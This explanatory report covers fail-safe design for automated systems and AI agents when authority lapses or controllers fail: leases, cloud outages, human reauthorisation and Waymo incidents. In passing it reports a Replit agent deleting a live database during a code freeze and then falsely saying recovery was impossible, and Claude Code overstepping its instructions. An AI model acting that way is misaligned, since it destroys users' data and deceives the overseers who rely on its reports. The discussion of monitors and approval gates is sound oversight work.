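OpenFlow, a protocol for running a network from a central controller, gives switches two ways to act without one. The controller normally installs rules, called flow entries, that determine how each switch handles traffic. Under the Open Networking Foundation's *OpenFlow Switch Specification Version 1.5.1* (2015), a switch that loses contact with all its controllers must immediately enter one of two modes:

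- In "fail secure mode", the switch keeps applying its flow entries, which still expire on schedule, and drops any packets meant for the controller.
- In "fail standalone mode", the switch handles all traffic as an ordinary Ethernet switch or router would.

Standalone mode fails open, because the controller's restrictions no longer apply. Secure mode starts as fail static and moves towards fail closed as flow entries expire. Suppose a switch has 1,000 flow entries, of which 600 expire within five minutes and 400 have no timeout. After five minutes, the switch drops any traffic that only the 600 covered. It applies the other 400 for as long as the controller is unreachable, however outdated they become.

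In a note on the settings of the software switch Open vSwitch, Tintel warns that standalone mode may be a security hazard because it allows all traffic. Tintel describes secure mode as dropping all traffic. That description fits a switch that has just started and has no entries yet.

Standalone mode, which fails open, can also interrupt traffic. In OpenStack, a system for running cloud services, some switches cleared their flow entries when the controller was overloaded or unreachable, which disrupted the network. The fix was to put those switches in secure mode so that they kept their entries (Launchpad, 2016). According to *Backport to liberty* (Mlnarik, 2016), the earlier software set no mode, so the switches defaulted to standalone.

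A switch also takes time to detect that it has lost contact with its controller. A Juniper Networks switch, for example, sends a test message every 10 seconds when the connection is idle. After 120 seconds without any message from the controller, it tries to reconnect for another 10 seconds and then changes mode. A revocation sent during those 130 seconds might not arrive, and the switch would still follow its old rules.

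When the connection returns, the switch keeps whatever entries it has. The controller can either read them to update its own records, or delete them all and start again. It shouldn't assume that they are the ones it installed, because a switch in standalone mode may add, change or delete any entry.

### A network that failed static

On 18 July 2025, during a hardware replacement at a Google data centre in the eastern United States, someone disconnected the wrong network switch instead of a spare that staff had already taken out of use. As a result, part of the network lost its control plane. Google's report, reproduced in Pingoru's *We are investigating elevated error rates with multiple products in us-east1* (2025), describes the network as "failing open". In this report's terms it failed static, because it kept running on the last information it had.

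Google's monitoring raised an alert at 07:06, and at 07:39 engineers still saw no effect on customers. At 07:50 the network's layout changed. Without a control plane, the network was using outdated layout information, so it overloaded some links and lost packets. Some customers had problems for up to 1 hour and 57 minutes.

The old settings therefore worked for at least 44 minutes, until the conditions they described changed. An operator can extend that period by postponing planned changes while the control plane is unavailable.

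### Lease length and outage length

Suppose a fleet of agents has ten-minute leases, and each agent renews after five minutes. If the agents started at different times, the leases at any moment have between 5 and 10 minutes left, spread evenly. An outage of up to 5 minutes ends no leases. An outage of D minutes, where D is between 5 and 10, ends a fraction (D − 5)/5 of them, which is 20% for 6 minutes, 50% for 7.5 minutes and 100% for 10 minutes.

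More generally, if a lease lasts L minutes and agents renew every R minutes, no lease ends in an outage shorter than L − R. The table gives four choices for a fleet of 10,000 agents:

| Lease | Renewed every | Longest outage that ends no lease | Longest an unreachable agent keeps its authority | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 33 |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 167 |
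| 3 hours | 5 minutes | 2 hours 55 minutes | 3 hours | 33 |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 0.9 |

Frequent renewal makes a long lease less risky. With a three-hour lease renewed every five minutes, an agent that can reach the control plane learns of a revocation within five minutes. Only an agent that has lost contact can keep acting for up to three hours. With a six-hour lease renewed every three hours, even an agent in constant contact might not learn of a revocation for three hours.

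An operator choosing between these has to compare the harm from a long outage with the harm an unreachable agent could do. Three hours may be acceptable for an agent that sorts support tickets but far too long for one that makes payments.

### The rush to renew

Leases can also run out after the control plane has returned, while agents wait for renewal. Suppose the control plane comes back after a 5-minute outage and all 10,000 agents are due for renewal. If it can renew 50 leases a second, it needs 200 seconds to serve them all.

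When the outage ends, the leases have between 0 and 5 minutes left. If the control plane renews them in random order, the average agent waits 100 seconds, so about a third of the leases (100/300) expire before they can be renewed, even though none expired during the outage. If it starts with the leases closest to expiry, it can renew them all in time, because it renews 50 per second and only about 33 are due to expire each second.

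The result is far worse if agents give up on a request after 30 seconds and send another, while the control plane works through all the requests in order:

1. In the first 30 seconds, the control plane answers 1,500 requests. The other 8,500 agents give up and ask again.
2. In the next 30 seconds, it answers 1,500 of the abandoned requests. The agents ignore these answers, and all 8,500 ask a third time.
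3. Every 30 seconds, the queue grows by 8,500 requests and shrinks by 1,500. After five minutes it holds about 80,000.
4. The first 1,500 agents are now due to renew again and have to join the end of the queue.

Ten minutes after the control plane returned, every lease has ended, even though the control plane has been working at full capacity throughout. If it had discarded requests older than 30 seconds, it would have finished in 200 seconds.

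The agents can help by using randomised exponential backoff. Each agent roughly doubles its wait after every failed attempt and adds a random amount, so that the agents don't all retry at the same time.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The lease system of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, collapsed in much this way. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a manager program holds a lease on each physical server that hosts customers' virtual machines. To keep the lease, the manager must complete a check of the server every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, an AWS database service.

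| Time (Pacific) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 October, 11:48 PM | DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region, and the checks began to fail. |
| Until 2:24 AM | Leases slowly expired across the region. |
| 2:25 AM | DynamoDB recovered, and the managers began re-establishing leases. |
| After 2:25 AM | There were so many servers that attempts timed out before they finished, and the managers queued them again. |
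| 4:14 AM | Engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected managers, which cleared their queues. |
| 5:28 AM | Every server had a lease again. |

Restoring the leases took 3 hours and 3 minutes, longer than the database outage itself, which lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes. AWS says the managers were in "congestive collapse" and that it had no established procedure for recovering from it. The company has since promised to test the recovery process and to limit new work according to the length of the queue.

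Virtual machines already running were unaffected because their servers carried on without a lease, but AWS would not start new ones on a server that had no lease. The system therefore failed static for existing work and closed for new work. The outage would have been much larger if AWS had also shut down every virtual machine whose server had lost its lease.

AWS's Redshift, a service for analysing large databases, replaces a computer if its credentials expire without renewal. During the outage it tried to do so, but starting the replacements required the control plane that had failed, so some databases were unavailable until 4:05 AM on 21 October.

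A customer's agent that deferred to a control plane like this one would have waited for hours. If the record-migration agent had kept its database locked while it waited, from 11:48 PM to 5:28 AM, the company would have lost £17,000 at £50 a minute. The agent should therefore make the data safe and release its lock before waiting for an answer.

### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

In June 2025, Google Cloud's policy checks failed because Service Control, the program that runs them, crashed. Service Control is part of the system that checks whether each request to a Google service is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google's incident report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), traces the failure to code added on 29 May for new quota checks. The code couldn't handle missing data, but nothing triggered it during its gradual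 release.

At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change containing blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region when it read the blank fields, and crashed again each time it restarted. Using one policy for a whole fleet saves work, but here it also spread a mistake to every region.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. In some larger regions, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they read from. The copies had no randomised backoff, and full recovery took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes in the central United States. Google's status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for the first announcement.

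Google promised to redesign Service Control to "fail open", so that requests can continue when a check fails. This is reasonable for quota checks, since the worst result is usually that some customers use more than they paid for. If a permission check failed open, strangers might read private files. Google did not say which checks the change would cover. An operator who wants the same protection could let quota checks fail open, while permission checks fail static for a few minutes and then fail closed.

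### Backup controllers

An operator can reduce the number of outages by having a second controller ready to take over. OpenFlow allows a switch to connect to several controllers, so the switch can keep operating if one fails. If there are only two controllers, though, neither can distinguish a crash of the other from a failure of the link between them.

Requiring a majority vote prevents an election from producing two leaders. In a group of five controllers, a leader needs three votes. Any two groups of three share at least one member, and each member votes only once per election, so two candidates can't both win. If the network splits the group into three and two, the three can continue and the two have to stop. The group can also lose any two members and still choose a leader.

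Requiring agreement can stop machines that are working properly. Pingoru records a Google incident in which the zones of a cluster lost contact with each other and with the witness, a third component that breaks ties. The zones could not safely reconcile their data, and some virtual machines became isolated. The cluster was designed to allow this interruption so that two zones would not make conflicting changes.

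A backup is also little help against a fault it shares with the primary system. Google Cloud (2026) describes a power failure on 20 October 2026 at a data centre in its London region. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, were supposed to start the emergency generators. One of the site's two power feeds had failed, and staff had disconnected the other for repairs. But the controllers' shared sensors were on the supply side of the open breaker, where there was still voltage.

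Both controllers ran the same program, so both wrongly detected a healthy supply and neither started the generators. Staff tried to transfer the load remotely through the controllers, which blocked the attempt because of the same false reading. The batteries ran out, and the main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes. Servers that issue permissions could fail together in the same way. A backup with different software and separate sources of information would protect against more faults, but it would cost more to build and test.

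### Two controllers and one machine

A controller may be replaced without being notified. Suppose controller A manages the bridge drone and loses contact with the other controllers for a few minutes, and the rest elect controller B. Both can still reach the drone. A orders it to photograph the fourth pier. B has reserved the airspace for a helicopter and orders the drone home. If the drone always obeys the latest order, it may turn back and forth until one of the controllers stops sending orders.

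Rising sequence numbers, the usual defence against replayed renewals, also prevent this. Each new leader takes the next number and includes it in every order, so once the drone has received an order marked 8 from B, it refuses A's orders, which are marked 7.

OpenFlow has a similar rule. Pfaff's *ofproto*, a correction to Open vSwitch, quotes the OpenFlow 1.2 requirement that a switch check a number called the generation ID when a controller asks to become master or slave. The master can change the switch's rules, while a slave can normally only read them. Controllers can also ask for an "equal" role, which gives several of them full control. The switch does not check the generation ID for that role, so those controllers have to avoid conflicts among themselves.

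The drone can't refuse A's orders until it has heard from B. So before B gives the airspace to the helicopter, it must contact the drone or wait until any lease A might have issued has expired, plus a margin for clock error. A also needs a lease on its own leadership, renewed by a majority of the controllers. If A is cut off from that majority, it can issue new leases only until its leadership lease expires, so B's wait has a definite end.

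The AWS outage began when the system failed to reject an outdated controller. Three controllers could update the list of network addresses for DynamoDB. One checked that its plan was newer than the last plan applied, but then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, a second controller applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow controller then overwrote the newer plan with its own, which the second controller deleted as out of date. This left the list empty, so nobody could find the database.

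The slow program had checked its plan only at the start. If the address list had stored the newest plan's number and compared it with the incoming plan's number at every update, it would have rejected the old plan.

### Faramesh and HearthNet

Two designs from 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control plane that checks every proposed action. It first converts the action into a standard form, so that different wordings of the same request get the same treatment. It then compares the action with the policy and the current state of the system, and permits it, denies it or holds it for a person to approve. A permitted action receives a signed pass that expires and is valid only for that action. The tool that carries out the action rejects any request without a pass.

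Faramesh fails closed. It denies an action if the policy is missing, if it can't get the information it needs, or if the system fails. In 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency stop, it denied or held the action every time.

Fatmi, who works at Faramesh Labs, ran the tests on a single computer, so they did not include a real network outage. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with a separate measure implying that about 7 in every 10,000 attempted actions ran without a valid pass. Fatmi attributes these actions to faults and malformed requests introduced during testing.

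Half of the decisions took less than 2.24 milliseconds, and one worker process could handle 7,800 actions a minute. Eight such workers could handle 10,000 agents that each act every ten seconds. Checking every action makes revocation almost immediate, but it also means that an agent stops at once in an outage, even a short one that an agent with a ten-minute lease could work through.

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses leases in a smart home. A root agent interprets the user's requests, and manager agents work out the commands for lights, speakers and other devices. Only the root agent can issue leases. Each lease names the manager, the device, the permitted operation and its limits, and an expiry time. It also identifies the version of the home's shared records that the decision relied on. The software that operates each device rejects a command if its lease has expired or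 relies on an old version of those records.

In one demonstration, the researchers restarted a manager, which then tried to repeat a command from before the restart. The records had changed in the meantime, so the root agent refused. The manager had to read the current records and request a new lease.

If a manager misses two heartbeats in a row, the root agent treats it as unresponsive and checks the records to see which of its tasks are complete. The root agent reassigns an unfinished task only if another manager has the abilities the task requires and the root agent can issue a new lease. Otherwise, the task waits for another attempt or for the operator's review.

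In tests, HearthNet rejected all five stale commands and all five expired or invalid leases, without rejecting any valid ones. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45%, although a simple comparison of dates and version numbers is unlikely to fail that often.

Zhan and colleagues describe no backup for the root agent, so if its computer fails, no manager can get a new lease. The root agent also relies on language models that run on other companies' servers. A broken internet connection could therefore stop it from issuing leases even if every device in the house was working. The loss of a database stopped AWS's managers from renewing their leases in a similar way.

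### A control plane that gives wrong answers

An attacker who takes over a control plane can renew leases that the operator wants to end. The renewals arrive on time with valid signatures, so the agents keep acting and never trigger a fallback rule for missed renewals. The HearthNet design does not cover this case because it assumes that agents may crash but will not deceive each other.

Even without an attacker, a wrong response can do more damage than no response. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-information system if that system failed to respond properly. During the October 2025 outage, the system responded with invalid information, so the bypass didn't start, and for almost three hours the site blocked customers who were entitled to use it.

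The operator can limit what a compromised control plane can grant. Suppose a manager signs a grant that lets a drone act until 18:00, using a key that the control plane does not have. The control plane can issue ten-minute leases under that grant but can't extend it. An attacker who takes over at 14:00 has at most four hours. The drone should also refuse any lease longer than ten minutes. Otherwise the attacker could issue one lasting until 18:00, which would remain valid even if the operator regained control before then.

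Requiring two signatures makes false renewals harder. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any one controller in a year. If a lease needs signatures from two of three controllers, the chance that the attacker can renew it falls to about 0.03%. This assumes the break-ins are independent. If all three controllers run the same software, one flaw could let the attacker take over all of them.

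Majority voting to choose a leader does not protect against controllers that send false information, because it usually assumes that controllers fail only by crashing. A group that must agree even when f members send false information normally needs at least 3f + 1 members, or four to tolerate one.

An attacker can also use a control plane to stop a fleet, by revoking its leases or refusing to renew them. With three controllers, the operator might let any one of them revoke a lease and require two to renew it. Revocation would then still work if two controllers were unreachable. But the chance that an attacker could stop the fleet would be almost 3% a year, about 100 times the chance of obtaining a false renewal.

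## Asking a human to reauthorise

A control plane applies rules written in advance. If those rules don't settle whether the work should continue, the system can ask a person authorised to decide. That person can consider circumstances nobody foresaw, but must be available, understand the question and give it proper attention.

### What the request should contain

Suppose the migration agent's grant expires at 22:00, after it has copied 1.2 million of 2 million customer records. The agent releases its lock, leaves the old database in use and asks its operator for permission to continue. A message reading "Permission expired. Continue?" would give the operator nothing on which to base a decision. A more useful request would have five parts:

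| Part | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| What lapsed | The grant to copy customer records expired at 22:00. Nobody has revoked it. |
| Present state | The new database holds 1.2 million records. The old one is complete, and the company is taking orders. |
| What is changing | Customers change about 50 records a minute, so the copies are going out of date. |
| Options | Copy the rest now, which blocks orders for 8 minutes; copy it at 03:00; or delete the copies and cancel the job. |
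| Effect of no answer | The agent stays stopped. At 22:30 the request goes to the operator's deputy. |

The first part matters because an operator who sees that someone revoked the grant should find out why before issuing another.

The agent shouldn't be the only source for these facts. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes an incident in July 2025 on Replit, a programming platform. An agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The records covered about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then falsely told the user that restoring the data was impossible. An operator who relied on that statement might have abandoned data that staff could recover.

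The enforcement gate can fill in most of the request from its own log and the databases instead of relying on the agent's account. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution for the company's programming agent, Claude Code. An automated check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A human approver will usually need some explanation, but the request can mark which statements come from the agent.

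### One action, one time window and one use

An approval can easily cover more than the approver intended. The UT Austin slides give the example of telling an agent to "fix grades and notify everyone", which leaves it to choose the students, the marks and the recipients. An operator who approves "finish the migration" may not realise that the agent counts deleting the old database as part of the job.

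The slides recommend approving one exact action, in five steps:

1. The agent prepares a full description of the action, including the conditions it relies on, without carrying it out.
2. Software calculates a digest of the description, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of it.
3. The operator approves that digest. The approval records who gave it and when, expires after 15 minutes and contains a random number.
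4. Just before the action, the gate checks that the approval is in date, that the digest still matches and that nobody has used the random number before. It also checks that the conditions still hold.
5. The gate admits the action and stores a receipt, which staff can compare with what actually happened.

For the migration, the conditions might be that the mapping is unchanged and that the new database still holds 1.2 million records. If a colleague corrects the mapping at 22:05, an approval given at 22:03 is no longer valid and the agent has to ask again. The random number prevents the agent from running the migration twice on the same approval.

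The 15-minute limit applies only to starting the job, so if the agent starts in the fourteenth minute, its 8-minute job will finish after the approval has expired. The approval should therefore also specify a new lease, of perhaps 10 minutes, that begins when the gate admits the first batch.

Matching digests is stricter than judging whether an earlier approval seems to cover an action. When Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to tidy up a set of proposed changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

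### The meaning of no answer

The system can't tell why an operator hasn't replied, so designers need to define what happens when a request goes unanswered. The UT Austin slides advise never treating an operator's unavailability as permission. Most systems continue by default when they can't complete a check, according to *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp from an industry standards group. The draft accepts this only where designers have explicitly justified it, as they might for emergency access.

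Several existing systems stop when no human answers. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told a United States senator that if its remote staff don't answer a truck's request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Claude Code prompts its user for a decision after an automated check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running without a user, the process ends.

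A system may not be able to wait long for approval. The bridge-inspection drone can hover for 8 minutes before it has to fly home to keep its battery reserve. Photographing one more pier takes a minute, so the operator has 7 minutes to approve it. The request should expire after those 7 minutes, or a late reply could send the drone back to work without enough battery.

The deadline can also leave time for a second person to answer. If the operator has three minutes, a deputy has the next three, and each answers 80% of requests in time, at least one of them will answer 96% of requests. The figure will be lower if the same thing, such as a meeting, delays both. Neither can help if the drone has lost its only link, because it can't send the request.

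### How long people take to respond

UN Regulation No. 157 gives a driver at least 10 seconds to take over from an automated car before the car begins to stop. If the end of automated driving is predictable, as it is at a motorway exit, the car has to ask early enough to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. From 130 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² takes 9 seconds, so the car has to ask at least 19 seconds ahead. A car whose authority expires at a known time could follow the same rule.

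Many drivers respond within 10 seconds, but some take much longer. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published a simulator study in which 26 drivers took over from an automated car in non-urgent conditions. When they had been watching the system, the median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds and the longest was nearly 26. When they had been reading a newspaper, the median was about 6.1 seconds and the longest was 21. The slowest drivers might have hurried in an emergency, but under the regulation their cars could have begun stopping before they responded.

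People who respond quickly may still respond badly. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning before the automation reached its limit. The drivers with 5 seconds acted sooner but generally handled the situation less well.

In 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues measured how long drivers took to steer steadily after the automation switched off. It switched off at regular intervals in one condition, and when drivers had been looking away from the road in the other. In both, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. At 100 km/h, a car travels about a kilometre in that time. After the first 10 seconds or so, drivers steered more steadily if the automation had switched off at regular intervals.

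All three studies used simulators, where a mistake can't hurt anyone, so drivers may respond differently on real roads. Approving a database migration also differs from steering, and the operator may need several minutes to read the request and check the mapping. But the advantage of a predictable handover suggests that the agent should ask before the grant expires. If it starts a 20-minute job at 21:48, it can calculate then that it won't finish by 22:00, and ask while the operator is still at work.

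### The San Francisco blackout

Even a quick approver can fall behind if many machines send requests at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. The cars still had permission to drive, and the remote workers only advise them, but a fleet that needed people to renew its authority would also depend on how many requests those people could handle.

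According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped at first but that requests overloaded the remote staff as the blackout continued into the evening. Videos showed cars stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail.

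The number of cars that stopped is unclear. Local News Matters reported over 1,500, but Waymo had just over 2,500 vehicles across five metropolitan areas at the time, so the figure may be for stoppages rather than separate cars.

The backlog also affected people trying to move the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and that emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo also blamed the surge in requests for the hotline's slow answers. A Waymo representative acknowledges in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

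Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area. It told its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to their depots in waves.

### How the backlog grows

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, the company said the average request takes "a matter of seconds" to answer and that the cars resolve most requests themselves before an answer arrives. It didn't disclose how many requests the cars make. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, found that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose this number. Without it, outsiders can't calculate whether 70 workers are enough for Waymo's fleet.

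To see why the number matters, suppose 2,500 vehicles each ask a question every 15 minutes, and 70 operators take 30 seconds to answer each one.

- The vehicles send 2,500 ÷ 15, or about 167 requests a minute.
- The operators answer 70 × 2 = 140 a minute.
- The backlog therefore grows by about 27 a minute and reaches 1,600 after an hour.
- At 140 answers a minute, a new request then waits about 11 minutes.

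A small change in how often the vehicles ask can make the difference between almost no delay and a serious backlog:

| Each vehicle asks every | Requests a minute | Backlog after an hour | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 83 | Almost none | Very short |
| 20 minutes | 125 | Almost none | Very short |
| 15 minutes | 167 | 1,600 | 11 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 250 | 6,600 | 47 minutes |

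The calculation assumes that waiting vehicles keep sending new requests. If each vehicle instead waits for its answer and then drives for 15 minutes before asking again, the number waiting at any moment levels off at 400. Each vehicle then waits just under three minutes, but may do so in the middle of a junction.

Adding operators after a backlog has formed does little unless the company adds many. If it goes from 70 operators to 84 after the first hour, they can answer 168 requests a minute, barely more than the number arriving, and would need 20 hours to clear the backlog of 1,600. With 100 operators, clearing it would take 48 minutes. Keeping the original 70 but halving the number of incoming requests would clear it in 28 minutes.

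### What Waymo changed

Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests. It said its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment and no longer suited the size of its fleet. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars don't need to request confirmation at dark signals. One decision by Waymo can then replace thousands of separate answers, but a mistake in that decision can spread to every car, much as a faulty policy spread through Google Cloud.

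City officials still doubted that Waymo had enough people for another emergency. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a hearing in March, a Waymo manager says the company forecasts demand and can add remote staff to match. That works best when demand is foreseeable, but a substation fire happens without warning. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

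### Approval fatigue

People can also answer without considering the question. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. The company interprets such high rates as a sign that many users click without reading.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people notice dangerous requests. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful user who refuses only those 10 approves 99%. A careless user who refuses 70 at random approves 93%, and on average lets through more than 9 of the 10 dangerous requests. The careful user has the higher approval rate, so a company has to test whether people notice the dangerous requests.

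Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more prompts.

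The decline fits the idea that people stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between testers, not a change in the same testers as they grew tired. The testers were working in an environment built for the study and might have been more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make an automated check the default. Even so, people would have to be several times more careful with their own projects to catch even half of such commands.

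### Fewer and better requests

One remedy is to let software handle most requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the check missed, so allowing either to block a command would have raised the total only to 89.6%. In an earlier trial on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%.

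Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

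A second remedy is to ask only about actions that could do serious harm. The UT Austin slides grade actions by their consequences:

| Kind of action | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Reading logs | Automatic |
| Local and reversible | Editing a private copy | Automatic, with a record of the changes |
| Shared and reversible | Posting a draft for colleagues | Notify someone |
| Significant effects outside | Sending an email, publishing a grade | One person approves the exact action |
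| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting data | Two people approve, or staff use an emergency procedure |

Bucci and colleagues justify this grading by arguing that if every action needs the same approval, people get more requests than they can tolerate and grant broad permission to stop the interruptions. Anthropic's usage figures support this account. They show that 62% of its users have at least once either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These figures show that people avoid frequent prompts, but not that grading by risk makes them read the remaining ones.

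A third remedy is to combine related requests, for example by asking for approval of a plan instead of each step. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they noticed a danger, so a test with dangerous steps hidden in plans would be more informative. Someone approving a whole plan may also let through one bad step among nine good ones, so they should be able to refuse any step separately.

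If the migration agent asked before each batch of 10,000 records, it would send the operator 80 requests for the remaining 800,000. The batches differ little, so the operator would learn almost nothing from the later requests. A single request that includes the mapping version and 20 sample addresses would give the operator a better chance of catching a fault.

### Who may answer

A request should go only to someone entitled to grant the permission. Waymo trains and certifies its remote workers for particular kinds of request, and its letter says each worker's account gives access only to the tools for those requests. The workers can't change these settings. An authoriser can similarly name in the original grant who may renew it and under what limits.

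The named person may be on holiday, ill or no longer in the job. Bucci and colleagues argue that when an agent acts, systems should check whether the person behind the grant can still authorise, redirect or revoke its work. They say current standards specify no signal for this. Revocation doesn't solve the problem, because someone who has lost the capacity to make decisions can't revoke a grant either. If an agent pays an elderly man's bills and he develops dementia, every payment may still pass its checks.

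The law addresses a similar problem with durable or lasting powers of attorney, in which people name someone to act for them if they lose capacity. A person who grants authority to a software agent could likewise name a successor and specify what evidence the successor needs before taking over. A company can more simply give the entitlement to a role, such as the head of customer data. The gate can then check who holds the role when the answer arrives, and reject an approval from someone who left the previous week.

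Some decisions need approval from more than one person. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, distinguish organisations with one final approver from those in which several independent approvers must each accept the risk. In their example, an online shop changes how it records unpaid orders, which affects both the orders and payments departments. If the departments are independent, neither can approve the change for the other.

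Each additional required approver makes it less likely that all of them will reply in time. If each is independently available 90% of the time, two are both available 81% of the time, and three are all available 73% of the time. An organisation can name a deputy for each approver, but one department's deputy shouldn't answer for another department. If two people with equal authority disagree and the system can wait safely, it should stay stopped until someone senior to both decides.

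### Officials on the spot

Sometimes the person entitled to direct a machine isn't its operator. A police officer can stop a robotaxi without having an account with the company that runs it. On 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction in Austin, Texas, when a Waymo car arrived. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes the recall filing, an officer signalled the car to stop and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle.

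Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a federal report that appears to describe the same crash, gives the speed as 8 mph (13 km/h) and records damage but no injuries. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November and filed a recall on 19 November. AutoSpies says the recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

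In effect, the car treated losing sight of the officer as permission to go. An order to stop should remain in force until someone with the authority to lift it does so, or until the car has good evidence that the officials have left. If neither happens, the car can ask its remote staff, who may be able to contact the police. But they shouldn't overrule the officer just because the road looks clear on camera.

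Recognising an official is also difficult. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if the police direct it onto a motorway where it isn't allowed to drive. A car can usually obey anyone who signals it to stop, since a false signal causes only a short delay. Passing a red light is riskier, so the car should first have stronger evidence that the person is entitled to wave it through.

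### Before the system resumes

Resuming can be unsafe even when a human has authorised it. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", although its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then passed the bus with the arms still extended, and no crash occurred.

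Waymo says its cars can reject advice, but this car followed a wrong answer that contradicted the signals in front of it. The car had requested help because its own detections were uncertain, so they may not have been enough to settle the question. It would be safer to send the question to a second person, with a close-up of the stop arm, whenever an answer conflicts with what the car has detected.

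The car's own test for resuming can also be wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed a month before the Austin incident, describes cars that stopped for school buses and moved off before the lights or stop arms had cleared. Waymo updated the software, but federal investigators later began examining whether the update had worked. Most of the violations they were investigating happened after the update, according to The Straits Times.

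Before any stopped system resumes, it should make four checks:

1. The approval is in date, unused and from someone entitled to give it.
2. The reason for stopping no longer applies. An approval after a revocation, for example, should refer to the fault that caused it.
3. The surroundings are still as the request described them. The drone checks for people under the bridge, and the agent checks whether another program has written to the new database.
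4. The system is fit to continue, with enough battery, working sensors and a record of any unfinished step.

If any check fails, the system stays in its safe state and sends a new request with a list of what has changed. If the operator approves the migration at 23:00 and every check succeeds, the agent first recopies the records that customers have changed since 22:00, about 3,000 in total. It can then copy one batch of 10,000 and compare a sample with the originals before copying the rest.

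## Combining the fallbacks and choosing their order

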